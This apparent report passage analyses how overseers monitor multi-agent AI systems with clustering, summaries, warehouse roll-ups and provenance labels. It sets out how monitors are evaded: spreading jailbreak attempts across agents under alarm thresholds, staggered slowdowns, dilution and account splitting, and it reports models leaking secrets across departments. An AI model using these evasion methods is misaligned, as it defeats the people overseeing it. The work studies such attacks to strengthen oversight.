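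2. It converts each task description into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups nearby ones into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from inside and just outside each cluster, then writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, which a model also names, until they form a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.
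5. It withholds clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.

The facets are fixed, as in a faceted schema, but the descriptions in them are free-form. The hierarchy is built from the data, so an analyst can find a category that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic reported one such case, a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that judged one conversation at a time would have missed the violation, which was in the pattern across accounts.

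Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, but invented conversations are likely to be tidier than real ones. An error rate of 6% is good enough for a survey of what people do. If the same rate applied to single conversations, Clio would mislabel 6,000 in every 100,000, and overseers could easily miss a violation that involves only four conversations among that many errors.

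The minimum group size causes a different problem. If the threshold is 25 accounts, three accounts that together hold 400 conversations about the same forbidden job would stay hidden. A ring of 40 accounts would also stay hidden if Clio split it into two clusters of 20. A lower threshold would reveal more of these groups but make individual users easier to recognise. A company could let a small safety team see the groups below the threshold, but those users' privacy would then depend on controls over the team.

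### Summaries of summaries

In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarization, for monitoring models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard (computer use). A model first summarizes each interaction. In a second pass, a model reads many summaries together, describes the overall pattern and flags possible harm for people to review.

Click farms, which generate fake clicks on advertisements, show why the second pass is useful. Opening a page and clicking on an advertisement is unremarkable, but hundreds of summaries describing the same thing stand out. The method also doesn't need a separate detector for each kind of abuse, so it can find harms that nobody has listed.

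The second pass can miss a cross-boundary violation if the first pass leaves out details that connect the actions. The model summarises the morning's 3,000-euro order without access to the afternoon's, so it may write "ordered office furniture" and drop the supplier and the amount, because neither looks important yet. The second pass then receives two harmless-looking summaries and cannot add up the orders. A company can reduce this risk by copying exact fields, such as the amount and the supplier, alongside each summary.

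The second pass also covers only the summaries in its batch. If a company batches them by account, the pass can't connect the parts of a job split between two accounts.

### Failure categories derived from an agent's own traces

More recent work builds categories for one agent system at a time. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) present AdaMAST, which turns a set of traces into a list of named ways the system fails. Nobody has to write the list by hand or label individual traces.

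The software first identifies the subject area, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops and tool errors. Models then propose failure codes on three fixed axes. System-level codes concern the software around the agents, role-specific codes concern one agent's job, and domain-specific codes concern knowledge of the task. Later steps merge duplicates and remove codes that lack evidence. Across 203 runs of this process, the median list length fell from 24 codes to 20.

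Some of the codes are quite specific. In security tasks, for example, AdaMAST found "defensive pivoting", in which an agent that is supposed to attack a system subtly shifts to defending it. A general list written in advance would probably not include this code.

Before anyone uses the list, four language models apply it independently to traces held back for the purpose. They label five traces per round, for up to five rounds, and the software revises the codes between rounds if the models disagree too much. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

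```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two annotators agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. AdaMAST accepts a list of codes if its coverage score is at least 0.70 and the average kappa over all pairs of models is at least 0.75 for broad areas of failure. Cemri and colleagues note that this level of agreement shows that models can apply the codes consistently, but the codes could still be wrong.

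To check that, they used TRAIL, a collection of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-made categories. They compared the models' labels with the engineers':

| Labels the models used | Level of comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's hand-made categories | Three broad areas | 0.516 |
| AdaMAST's codes, same models and prompts | Three broad areas | 0.682 |
| AdaMAST's codes, with cited evidence and discussion | Three broad areas | 0.725 |
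| AdaMAST's codes, matched to TRAIL's categories | 20 categories | About 0.34 |

The derived codes did better than the hand-made ones, but the broad areas are only reasoning, planning and system failures. Overseers usually need finer distinctions, and agreement on those was much weaker. The 0.682 figure also counts a label if any one of the four models assigned it. It falls to 0.500 if two models must agree and to 0.307 if three must. With cited evidence and discussion, the scores fall less, from 0.761 to 0.725 and 0.645.

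The codes are also a weak sign that a run has failed. On 17 tasks where a coding agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, successful runs had a median of three failure codes and failed runs had four. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues had a model check each code on the list before judging whether a run had succeeded. On mathematics problems, this lowered the model's accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, because it found genuine flaws in successful runs and judged those runs to be failures. An overseer who treats each code as a violation can expect many false alarms.

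Much of the benefit may come from having a list at all. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent review its own work on 50 tasks. The agent solved 25 without the reviews, 30 with free-form reviews, 34 with an older fixed list of 14 failures and 35 with the list of codes AdaMAST derived. The one-task difference is weak evidence that the derived list was better than the fixed one.

AdaMAST is meant for improving agents, and an agent can break a policy without failing at its task. If `buyer-2` places a forbidden order without error, it may receive no failure code. The method could in principle derive categories of policy violation instead, including ones its designers did not expect, but only from behaviour that appears in the sampled traces. Rare violations would be easy to miss. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of traces, a random sample of 40 has only a 33% chance of containing it.

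Lists derived from different systems also have little in common. Across six subject areas, Cemri and colleagues found that two lists shared, on average, 14% of all the codes that appeared in either. Two lists of 20 codes with that overlap would share about five. Much of the difference is deliberate, since the systems have different tools and roles. But if each department derived its own list, an overseer comparing them would again have to work out which names meant the same thing. One list derived from all the departments' traces would avoid this, although the departments would first have to let the same software read their logs.

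## Data warehouse roll-ups and a campaign spread over twenty agents

Once departments use the same labels, a company can count their records together. It usually does this in a data warehouse, a database that gathers records from many systems for analysis. Analysts usually look at totals, such as requests per agent per day, rather than single records. A violation can stand out in one set of totals and be invisible in another.

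### Facts, dimensions and the data cube

A warehouse stores events in a fact table, with one row for each event. A row holds measures, which are numbers to add up, and keys that point to other tables. Here are two invented rows:

```
request  day     agent    account  tool          forbidden
r-9041   12 Nov  buyer-2  a-0317   place_order   0
r-9042   12 Nov  help-5   a-1186   search_files  1
```

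The measure `forbidden` is 1 if a safety filter classed the request as forbidden. Day, agent, account and tool are dimensions, which are independent ways of grouping events, much like a librarian's facets. Each dimension can have its own table. The agent table might list each agent's team and department, so that the fact table doesn't have to repeat them. *Data Cube* (Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1997) calls this design a star schema if each dimension has a single table. In a snowflake schema, a dimension has several tables, such as one for agents and another for departments.

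Rolling up means moving to a coarser grouping, such as from days to months or from agents to departments. An analyst can also drop a dimension. Gray and colleagues mark a dropped dimension with the value `ALL`, so the row `(12 Nov, ALL, a-0317)` holds one account's total for the day across all agents. Drilling down is the reverse, moving from a total to the finer totals that make it up.

The data cube holds the totals for every combination of dimensions at once. Each dimension is either in a grouping or out of it, so *d* dimensions give 2^*d* groupings. Six dimensions give 64 and eight give 256. If dimension *i* has *Lᵢ* levels, such as day, month and year, the number of groupings is:

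```
(L₁ + 1) × (L₂ + 1) × … × (L_d + 1)
```

The extra 1 in each bracket counts the option of leaving that dimension out. Suppose the cube has eight dimensions, where time and agent have three levels each, account has two, and the other five have one each. It then has 4 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,536 groupings.

### One campaign, grouped by agent and by account

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attacker who uses 20 compromised accounts to make five jailbreak attempts each, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. The 100 attempts are spread over 45 agents, so each agent receives two or three. These make up about 1% of an agent's requests, too few to set off its alarm, which has a threshold of 3%. The scenario comes from an exercise in which a generative model proposed threats and an expert reviewed them, so it shows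 how such a campaign could work but not how common it is.

The following example adapts the scenario to rounder numbers, which are also illustrative. Twenty agents each handle 500 requests in a day. The 10,000 requests come from 2,000 accounts, and each account sends one request to each of five agents. The attacker owns 20 of the accounts, and all the requests from those accounts are forbidden. Each agent receives five of these 100 forbidden requests.

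| Grouping | Rows | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 10,000 requests, 1% forbidden |
| Agent | 20 | Every agent at 1% |
| Account | 2,000 | 20 accounts at 100%, 1,980 at zero |
| Agent and account | 10,000 | One request per row, 100 of them forbidden |

The totals by agent give an overseer 20 identical rows and no reason to investigate any of them. Drilling down into one agent doesn't help much, because its 500 requests came from 500 different accounts, and the five forbidden ones could easily have come from a few careless customers. To find the campaign, the overseer has to drop the agent dimension and group by account.

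Each agent could receive 15 forbidden requests a day without setting off the 3% alarm, for a total of 300 a day across the fleet. The attacker doesn't need to coordinate the requests carefully. If each of the 100 requests went to a random agent, the chance that any agent received more than 15 would be below 0.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar trick that relies on timing. An alarm goes off if an agent runs slowly for five minutes, so an attacker slows down five agents for just under five minutes, then another five, and so on through a fleet of 20. A quarter of the agents are slow at any moment, but no agent is slow for long enough to set off the alarm.

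### Two different days with the same agent totals

Suppose the company requires a person to review any account that makes three or more forbidden requests in a day. On another day there is no attacker, but 100 customers each make one forbidden request by accident, and each agent again receives five of them.

| | Campaign | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 100 | 100 |
| Forbidden requests per agent | 5 | 5 |
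| Accounts that made one or more | 20 | 100 |
| Most by one account | 5 | 1 |
| Accounts that need review | 20 | 0 |

The agent totals are the same on both days, so nobody can tell from them whether any accounts need review, or which ones. Better statistical methods would not help, because the totals no longer contain that information.

A roll-up is computed from the detailed rows, so it can make a pattern easier to notice. But if a policy fails the same-record test on those rows, overseers can't use the roll-up to determine whether agents violated the policy.

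Grouping by account has its own weaknesses. An attacker can lower an account's rate of forbidden requests by adding harmless ones. If an account sent five forbidden requests and 495 harmless ones, only 1% of its traffic would be forbidden, which is why the review rule uses a count. An attacker can also split the work over more accounts, as *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) shows.

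### When totals may be added

Analysts often compute one total from other totals, such as a department's total from those of its agents. A measure is summarizable if this gives the same answer as computing it from the detailed rows. *A Novel Query-Based Approach for Addressing Summarizability Issues in XOLAP* (2013) lists three conditions from Lenz and Shoshani that guarantee summarizability.

First, the hierarchy must be strict, meaning that each item belongs to only one group at the level above. If one of the 20 agents works for two departments and both count its 500 requests, the departments' totals add up to 10,500 instead of 10,000.

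Second, the hierarchy must be complete, meaning that every item belongs to some group. If nobody has assigned a new agent to a department, the departments' totals come to only 9,500. The two errors can cancel out, so a correct grand total does not prove the hierarchy is sound.

Third, the kind of measure must suit the calculation. *Controlling the Correctness of Aggregation Operations During Sessions of Interactive Analytic Queries* (2021) distinguishes three kinds:

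- A flow accumulates over a period, like requests. Analysts can add it across agents and across days.
- A stock is a level at one moment, like the number of permissions an agent holds. An agent that holds ten permissions on Monday and the same ten on Tuesday does not hold 20.
- A value per unit, such as a price per token, does not give a meaningful total when added.

The same work points out that it is unclear how to determine the full set of values that completeness requires. This matters for agents because an unregistered agent would be missing from both the official list and the totals, so the two would agree.

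Lenz and Thalheim (2009) warn in *A Formal Framework of Aggregation for the OLAP-OLTP Model* that rolling up averages can falsify the result. If one agent makes 500 requests, 1% of them forbidden, and another makes 50, 10% of them forbidden, the average of the two rates is 5.5%. The combined rate is 10 out of 550, or 1.8%. Storing the counts of forbidden and total requests, and dividing only at the end, avoids this error. Gray and colleagues call functions like the average algebraic, because a fixed number of stored values per group is enough to combine them.

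Storing the denominator also prevents false alarms. In another scenario from Nguyen and colleagues, a system rejects 1,500 of 10,000 documents for poor quality, and 1,400 of the rejected documents come from one source. The other sources have a rejection rate of 11%, so their 100 rejections came from about 900 documents. The first source supplied the other 9,100, so its rejection rate is about 15%, not far above the rest. Without these totals, an overseer could mistake its 1,400 rejections for a sign of a serious fault.

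### Counting accounts across agents

Counts of requests can be added across agents because each request goes to only one agent, but counts of accounts cannot, because one account may deal with several agents. In the example, each of the 20 agents deals with 500 accounts, and adding these counts gives 10,000, five times the real number. Each agent also receives forbidden requests from five accounts, which gives a total of 100 accounts. That total is correct for the day of the accidents, but on the day of the campaign only 20 accounts sent forbidden requests.

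By Lenz and Thalheim's criterion, counts can be added together only if the sets counted are disjoint. The agents' sets of accounts overlap, so adding their counts would count some accounts more than once. An exact total requires keeping the list of accounts behind each count, and that list can grow without a fixed limit. Gray and colleagues call functions that need unbounded storage holistic. Their examples are the median, the most frequent value and rank, but an exact count of distinct accounts also meets their definition.

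Engineers can get around the problem with a mergeable sketch, a small summary of a set that they can combine with summaries of other sets. One simple kind works as follows:

1. As in sampling by account, a hash function turns each account's identifier into a number between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent's sketch keeps the 200 smallest numbers, without repeats.
3. To merge sketches, the software pools their numbers, removes duplicates and again keeps the 200 smallest.
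4. If the result has fewer than 200 numbers, there are exactly that many accounts. Otherwise, the estimate is 199 divided by the largest number kept.

With 2,000 accounts, the 200th smallest number will be close to 0.1, so the estimate will be close to 1,990. The typical error is about 7%, and longer sketches reduce it.

If each agent keeps a separate sketch of the accounts that made forbidden requests, the merged sketch has 20 numbers on the day of the campaign and 100 on the day of the accidents, so the overseer can tell the days apart. When 100 forbidden requests come from 20 accounts, at least one account must have made five or more, so the overseer knows that the review rule applies. If the 100 requests came from 60 accounts, the overseer could not tell whether any account had made three or more, because a sketch does not count each account's requests.

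The sketches also merge correctly only if every agent's software uses the same hash function and the same account identifiers.

### Shared dimensions across departments

Data warehouses keep identifiers consistent with Kimball Group's *conformed dimensions*, also called shared dimensions. Dimension tables conform when the attributes they have in common use the same column names and the same set of values. Analysts can then line up totals from separate fact tables in one report, which Kimball Group calls drilling across.

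The three chair orders from Norden Office are each tagged with a different word for the seller. If the company had one supplier table that listed Norden Office as `s-041`, and every department used that key in its orders, an analyst could find all three with a single query. Librarians call related items scattered in this way distributed relatives.

Without a shared account table, grouping requests by account would not expose the campaign. Suppose four departments run five agents each and number their customers separately. If each attacking account makes two of its five requests in one department and one in each of the others, no customer number has three requests, so every department would apply the review rule correctly and find nothing.

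One department that keeps its own numbering is enough to make the company-wide totals wrong. Packt's *Conformed Dimensions*, from a data-warehouse textbook, therefore treats shared dimensions as a policy for the organisation's chief information officer to mandate. Most of the work is in agreeing on the dimensions and maintaining them. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether two accounts with the same payment card are one customer. The warehouse will count one customer twice if the table wrongly keeps the accounts separate, and innocent customers may be sent for review if it wrongly merges strangers.

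Some evidence suggests that linking logs improves detection. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests detection methods on 26 types of anomaly, of which 18 are confined to one layer of a computer system and eight cross at least two. A method that links logs by person and by service had its largest advantage on those eight. Attacks within one layer of running software could be detected without linking, from a single suspicious system call. Eight types are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect.

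Linking did not help when the evidence existed only as a total. Three types of data theft showed up only as an unusual volume in one aggregated log. Only one method detected any of them. It caught 40% of one type, 20% of another and none of the third, and it raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

### Bridge tables for delegation

A fact table normally has one column for the agent, but a delegated request can involve several agents, and each agent takes part in many requests. Recording only the first agent would leave out `shipping-1` whenever `buyer-2` delegates to it. Repeating the row for both agents would count the request twice.

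A bridge table avoids both problems by giving each pairing of a request and an agent its own row:

| Request | Agent | Role | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-9041 | buyer-2 | Delegated the work | 0.5 |
| r-9041 | shipping-1 | Carried it out | 0.5 |

An overseer can now find every request that `shipping-1` took part in, whichever agent called it. The shares for each request add up to 1, so totals that use them stay correct. The shares are useful for dividing costs between agents but wrong for enforcing limits. An agent that takes part in four forbidden requests, with a half share in each, would score only two and stay under a limit of three. For limits, the overseer should instead count each request once for every agent involved.

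A second bridge table can list each agent together with every agent that worked under it, directly or through others. A chain of four agents needs six pairs, and a chain of ten needs 45. An overseer can then check in one query whether any agent below `buyer-2` used a permission that `buyer-2` lacks, without following each trace upward.

### Dated versions of agents, permissions and policies

Dimension tables change. An agent moves to another department, loses a permission or gets a new model. If the company overwrites the old value, its past events appear under the new one. The usual solution is to add a row for each version and date it:

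| Key | Agent | May read staff database | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | shipping-1 | Yes | 1 September | 10 November |
| 42 | shipping-1 | No | 10 November | |

Suppose `shipping-1` read the staff database on 8 November. With dated rows, the overseer can see that `shipping-1` had permission at the time. If the company had overwritten "yes" with "no", the read would look like a violation. The opposite error is worse for oversight. If a company grants a permission on 10 November and overwrites the old value, an unauthorised read on 8 November looks legitimate.

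Policies also need dates, as the email audit's reference to version 3 of P-7 shows. Records of department membership need them as well, or last month's departmental totals will change whenever an agent changes departments.

A single pair of dates still allows backdating. Someone could add a row on 12 November stating that a permission had been in force since 1 November, and an earlier violation would then look permitted. A separate column recording when each row was added would expose the late change.

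Timestamps are also only as accurate as the clocks that produce them. Nguyen and colleagues describe two servers, one whose clock is three seconds fast and one whose clock is two seconds slow, so simultaneous events appear five seconds apart. If an agent reads a file within a few seconds of losing permission, an overseer may be unable to tell which happened first.

Versions can also cause counting errors. An account whose details change at noon has two keys that day, and a query that groups by key would split its requests between them. Queries that total requests should group by the account's permanent identifier instead.

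### Which totals to compute in advance

Large tables take time to search, so warehouses compute frequently requested totals in advance and store them in summary tables. Harinarayan, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Implementing Data Cubes Efficiently*, mention that the department-store chain Mervyn's had 2,400 of these summary tables. In their test, finding one supplier's total took 2.4 seconds from a table of supplier totals and 226 seconds from the most detailed grouping, which had six million rows.

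Gray and colleagues expected a full cube to be only a little larger than its most detailed grouping. If dimension *i* has *Cᵢ* values, the detailed grouping has up to *C₁ × C₂ × … × C_d* rows, and the cube has up to *(C₁ + 1) × (C₂ + 1) × … × (C_d + 1)*. With four dimensions of 100 values each, the cube is 4% larger. Harinarayan and colleagues object that this assumes every combination of values occurs. Most combinations were missing from their sales data, and the cube had 19 million rows, more than three times as many as the detailed grouping.

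Agent logs are likely to be sparse in the same way, and identifiers with many distinct values make the problem worse. Suppose the 10,000 requests have eight dimensions, including a session identifier that is different for every request. Half of the 256 groupings include the session, and each of those has 10,000 rows, for a total of 1.28 million rows, or 128 times the size of the fact table.

Most of these groupings aren't worth storing. Harinarayan and colleagues arrange the groupings in a lattice, where one lies below another if an analyst can compute it from the other alone. Totals by agent and totals by account both lie below totals by agent and account, but neither lies below the other. Weekly and monthly totals are also unordered, since some weeks span two months. In the sales data, two groupings were as large as the detailed one, so storing them saved no time. Leaving them out cut the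 cube from 19 million rows to seven million.

A greedy method chooses among the rest. It starts with the detailed grouping and repeatedly adds whichever grouping most reduces the total number of rows read over all possible queries. The result is not always optimal, but with *k* additions the method achieves at least *1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k* of the greatest possible reduction. That is 75% for two additions and never less than 63% for any number.

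In the twenty-agent example, the method favours the wrong totals for detecting the campaign. The detailed grouping has 10,000 rows. Storing the 20 agent totals means reading 9,980 fewer rows for a query by agent and 9,980 fewer for the grand total, a saving of 19,960. Storing the 2,000 account totals means reading 8,000 fewer rows for a query by account and 8,000 fewer for the grand total, a saving of 16,000. A company with room for only one of these sets would therefore store the agent totals, in which every agent's rate is 1%.

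Choosing totals for speed does no lasting harm while the company keeps the detailed rows, because it can still query them by account, only more slowly. If it later deletes those rows and keeps only the totals, it can no longer run queries that the totals don't cover. Before deleting anything, the company should list the groupings that its policies depend on. Checking a rule about an account's requests in one day requires totals by account and day, and checking the rule about same-day orders requires amounts by supplier and day. Those two tables may be much smaller than a combined one, but the company couldn't later use them to find one account's orders from one supplier.

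Companies also save space by dropping small cells, which are totals based on only a few events, or by merging them into a row called "other". In the example, every combination of agent and account has just one request, so a minimum of two requests per row would remove all 10,000 rows. A minimum of ten would also remove every account total but keep the agent totals, which have 500 requests each.

A safer rule is to total by account first and then keep every account with at least one forbidden request, however few requests it made. This keeps 20 rows on the day of the campaign and 100 on the day of the accidents. The rule works only for requests that the filter recognised as forbidden.

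## An information barrier between two agents

An overseer could expose the twenty-agent campaign by grouping requests by account, because every row included the account. For some violations, the log has no such column to group by. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes an organisation with two agents. Agent A may read a deal room, a store of confidential documents that could move a company's share price. Agent B may send messages to a trading desk. Neither action breaks a rule by itself, but a violation occurs if something A learned in the deal room reaches the traders through B.

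### Two runs with the same action log

Suppose the log records who did what, when, and whether the agent had permission:

```
09:14  agent-a  read  deal-room/heron-terms.pdf  allowed
10:05  agent-b  send  trading-desk               allowed
```

In one possible run, A passed B the price a bidder planned to offer for a listed company called Heron, and B included it in the message. In another, B summarised the morning's newspapers. The log is identical in both runs, so the policy fails the same-record test. An overseer can sort the rows by any combination of agent, hour, tool and department, and the two runs will still match.

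Timestamps can rule out a violation. If B sent the message at 9:00 and A first opened the deal room at 9:14, the message cannot contain anything A read there. This rarely helps, because A may read the deal room every morning and B may write to the desk all afternoon.

### Typing and relations

Janssen's criterion is that a record can settle a question like this only if it has two things. One is a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories in the rule. Here it would mark the deal room as a confidential source and the trading desk as a place its contents must not reach. The other is the relation the rule depends on, in this case the provenance relation between A's read and B's message. A record with both might look like this:

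| Event | Action | Type | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ev-401 | A reads `heron-terms.pdf` | Confidential source | |
| ev-407 | A writes `notes-12.txt` | Internal file | ev-401 |
| ev-415 | B reads `notes-12.txt` | Internal file | ev-407 |
| ev-418 | B messages the trading desk | Barred recipient | ev-415 |

Without the last column, an overseer would know that A read something confidential and that B wrote to the traders, but not that the two events were connected. Without the types, the overseer could follow a chain from one file to one message but could not tell that it crossed a barrier.

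Janssen applies the criterion to four yes-or-no questions that might come up in oversight under the EU AI Act:

| Question | What the log must add |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Types for the data and for the channel |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had authority to intervene, and how much time they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | The link from read to message, and types for both sides |
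| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | When someone granted or withdrew it, and what it covered |

Only the information barrier clearly requires both typing and a relation. The criterion requires both for every question, but Janssen lists only types for the first and only relations for the second and fourth. Crossing a boundary could also count as a relation, and Janssen wants the word read broadly, but a broader reading makes the criterion exclude less.

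Janssen's argument for necessity is close to a definition, as is Nian and colleagues' proposition about required fields. Janssen assumes a log without types or relations, then observes that the answers depend on them. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain both. The criterion is still a handy checklist. Olegård, Axelsson and Li (2025) write in *When is logging sufficient?* that cyberattack investigators agree they need logs, but that little is known about what information the logs should contain.

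Assigning a type to a record often requires judgement. For instance, someone has to decide how long a meaningful review takes before a log can record that a person meaningfully reviewed an agent's decision. Janssen's *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (2026), a proposed vocabulary for such records, uses 60 seconds by default, five minutes for complex clinical cases and 15 seconds for some fraud alerts. No statute sets these figures. Janssen developed the vocabulary through a consultancy that sells AI governance services, and discloses that interest.

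The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can have every type and link and still be false if someone mislabelled the deal room or left out an inconvenient event.

Janssen plans to test the criterion with three panels of experts. The first panel will get an action log, the second will also get provenance links, and the third will get links and legal types. Each expert will answer the four questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial. The July 2026 report had no results, and none had appeared by early December. Comparing the second and third panels should be more informative, because the first panel's log leaves out the answers by design.

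### Noninterference and taint tracking

Whether an overseer can check the barrier from one run depends on what "reached B's message" means. The strictest definition is noninterference. As Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain it, the actions of users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. For the two agents, this means that B's messages to the traders must be the same whatever the deal room contains. Compare two possible runs that differ only in the deal room:

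| Deal room | B's message |
|---|---|
| A bidder will offer 40 euros a share for Heron | "Heron looks cheap" |
| Nobody plans to bid | "Heron looks fairly priced" |

Neither message quotes a confidential document, and either could come from an honest analyst. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing the two. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement that forbids such leaks a hyperproperty, because it applies to the set of runs a system could produce. They contrast it with the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, which anyone can check on a single run.

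An auditor can't repeat past events with different data in the deal room, but engineers can run a similar comparison in a test. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that combine several language models, replays a run with one hidden piece of data changed and everything else the same, including the random seed. If the system acts differently before it should have access to that data, it has a forbidden dependency on it. The method works even if the log omits the access.

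If the model's output varies by chance, testers have to compare success rates over many runs, not just a single pair. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 50% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. Two runs from different conditions have different outcomes half the time, but so do two runs from the first condition. Distinguishing 50% from 60% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 runs in each condition.

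Noninterference can also be too strict. Suppose the legal department forbids all agents from commenting on Heron while the deal is pending. B's silence now depends on the deal room, so this precaution violates noninterference. Security engineers handle such cases with declassification, a rule that permits the release of specified information.

Taint tracking uses a more practical definition. Software attaches a label to data from a sensitive source, copies the label to whatever an agent produces from that data, and checks for the label before sending anything out. B's 10:05 message would carry the "deal room" label, so an overseer would need only the record of that run.

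A language model mixes all its inputs, and the software cannot determine which of them influenced the output. *SPA* (2026), a security system for agents, therefore gives a model's output the combined labels of all its inputs. If the labelling is complete, an unlabelled message cannot contain anything from the deal room. A labelled message may still be harmless, because B may have had A's notes in its input but written about something else.

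Overseers can therefore use labels of this kind to show that the barrier held, but not that an agent breached it. The organisation can get a definite verdict by changing the rule to "B may not send the traders anything with a deal-room label". This rule is stricter than the original, so B will have to hold back some innocent messages.

### Project Titan

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) study a similar problem between departments. In their main example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. Its agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing department's agent receives the log, but nobody has told it that the name is secret. Its job is to keep customers informed, so it mentions the fix in an email to them.

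Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation. Each action passes the checks of the department that performs it, but the sequence breaks an organisation-wide rule. They prove that a checker with only one department's data cannot reliably detect such violations. Marketing's data is the same whether Titan is a secret or a public product, so the rule fails the same-record test on that data. A cruder local rule, such as blocking every email based on research material, would catch the violation but also block many harmless emails.

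Their solution, Distributed Sentinel, attaches a small program called a sidecar to each agent to intercept its messages. It handles the Titan email as follows:

1. The research sidecar attaches a signed token to the log entry. The token refers to Titan's entry in the research department's data and includes the condition "no external audience".
2. The token stays with the information when the marketing agent drafts its email.
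3. Before the email goes out, the marketing sidecar asks the research sidecar whether Titan may go to an external audience.
4. The research sidecar answers "false", and the marketing sidecar blocks the email.

The token identifies both the source and the type of restriction, as Janssen's criterion requires. Marketing learns that it is not allowed to send the email, but not why. The whole check adds about 106 milliseconds to each action.

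### How well Distributed Sentinel performed

Wu and Gong tested the system on 200 scenarios of their own, 160 with a violation and 40 without. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. The counts below follow from their percentages, and the second row is a calculation for comparison:

| Method | Violations blocked (of 160) | Safe cases blocked (of 40) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
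| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Blocking everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |
| Prompt-based filter | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Keyword rules | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |

The prompt-based filter is a language model that judges one action at a time without other departments' data. Distributed Sentinel's score fell to 0.53 without the tokens and to 0.62 without the queries between departments, which suggests that it depends heavily on both.

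F1 makes a system that blocks too much look better than it should on this benchmark, because four in five scenarios are violations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages break a rule. At the benchmark's rates, Distributed Sentinel would block 96 of those and about 2,700 harmless messages. In practice it should block fewer harmless messages, because Wu and Gong designed the benchmark's safe cases to resemble violations. The 24 practitioners who reviewed a sample of the system's decisions estimated that it would block under 2% of legitimate operations. At 2%, it would still block about two harmless messages for every violation it caught.

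Wu and Gong built both the system and the benchmark, so the system may do worse on other people's scenarios. Their published code has a special rule for side-channel attacks, in which an agent infers a secret from metadata or behaviour. Side-channel attacks account for 19 of the 36 extra violations that Distributed Sentinel caught compared with the prompt-based filter.

An ordinary rule-based checker did even better with full information. Wu and Gong gave it the sensitivity and owner of 82 types of data and a list of which departments may share what, and it agreed with the benchmark's labels in 98.5% of cases. This supports the case for typing, although the benchmark's templates may encode much the same rules.

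With no outside check, eight language models committed the violations at rates ranging from 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent's instructions covered only its own department's policies, the prompts emphasised completing the task, and the tools returned no information about restrictions. The rates therefore measure how often a model breaks rules it hasn't been told about, rather than rules it has been given.

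The exact figures are also doubtful, because Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate implies 22 violations in 160 cases, but the breakdown by attack type adds up to only six, or about 4%.

### Facts that are harmless until someone combines them

Wu and Gong's completeness theorem applies to rules that can only become stricter as facts are added. For these rules, if every constraint is in at least one department's data, some department's own check will block anything that a check of the combined data would block. The theorem applies to Titan because the research department's data is enough to show that the name is secret.

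It fails when facts violate a policy only in combination. Suppose a policy forbids any message that would let outsiders work out that Heron is a takeover target. The deal team allows agents to mention that the organisation is advising on the purchase of a listed furniture maker. The travel department allows agents to mention that two deal lawyers flew to Tampere. Heron is the only listed furniture maker in Tampere, so an email containing both facts identifies the target.

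Distributed Sentinel's basic procedure checks each source separately. The deal team's sidecar approves the first fact, the travel department's sidecar approves the second, and the email goes out. The deal team's data may include the rule, but it doesn't include the flight information.

The proof assumes that a department with the constraint can also recognise the violation. The theorem is correct if one department's data contains everything needed to trigger a rule, but this condition excludes violations that involve combining harmless fields or reconstructing a secret from fragments. These make up 40 of the benchmark's 160 violations.

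Distributed Sentinel still caught 38 of those 40, probably because its code adds features the theorem doesn't cover: a cumulative risk score and rules against specific combinations, such as salaries with personal data. Wu and Gong leave to future work a general method for detecting re-identification from combined data.

A single checker that receives both tokens could apply a rule about the pair, but someone would have to write that rule, and the benchmark's 82 types of data form 3,321 pairs and 88,560 groups of three. Writing rules for facts combined across companies is even harder, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may recombine data in ways that no single assessment would predict.

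### The costs of recording provenance

The most immediate problem is over-labelling. Suppose B reads 50 documents a day and keeps them all in its context, and each has a 2% chance of having a deal-room label. B will read at least one labelled document on 64% of days, and everything it writes afterwards will have the label too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and describes more precise labelling of a language model's output as an open problem. It suggests estimating how much each input contributed, for example by removing one and measuring how the agent's actions change.

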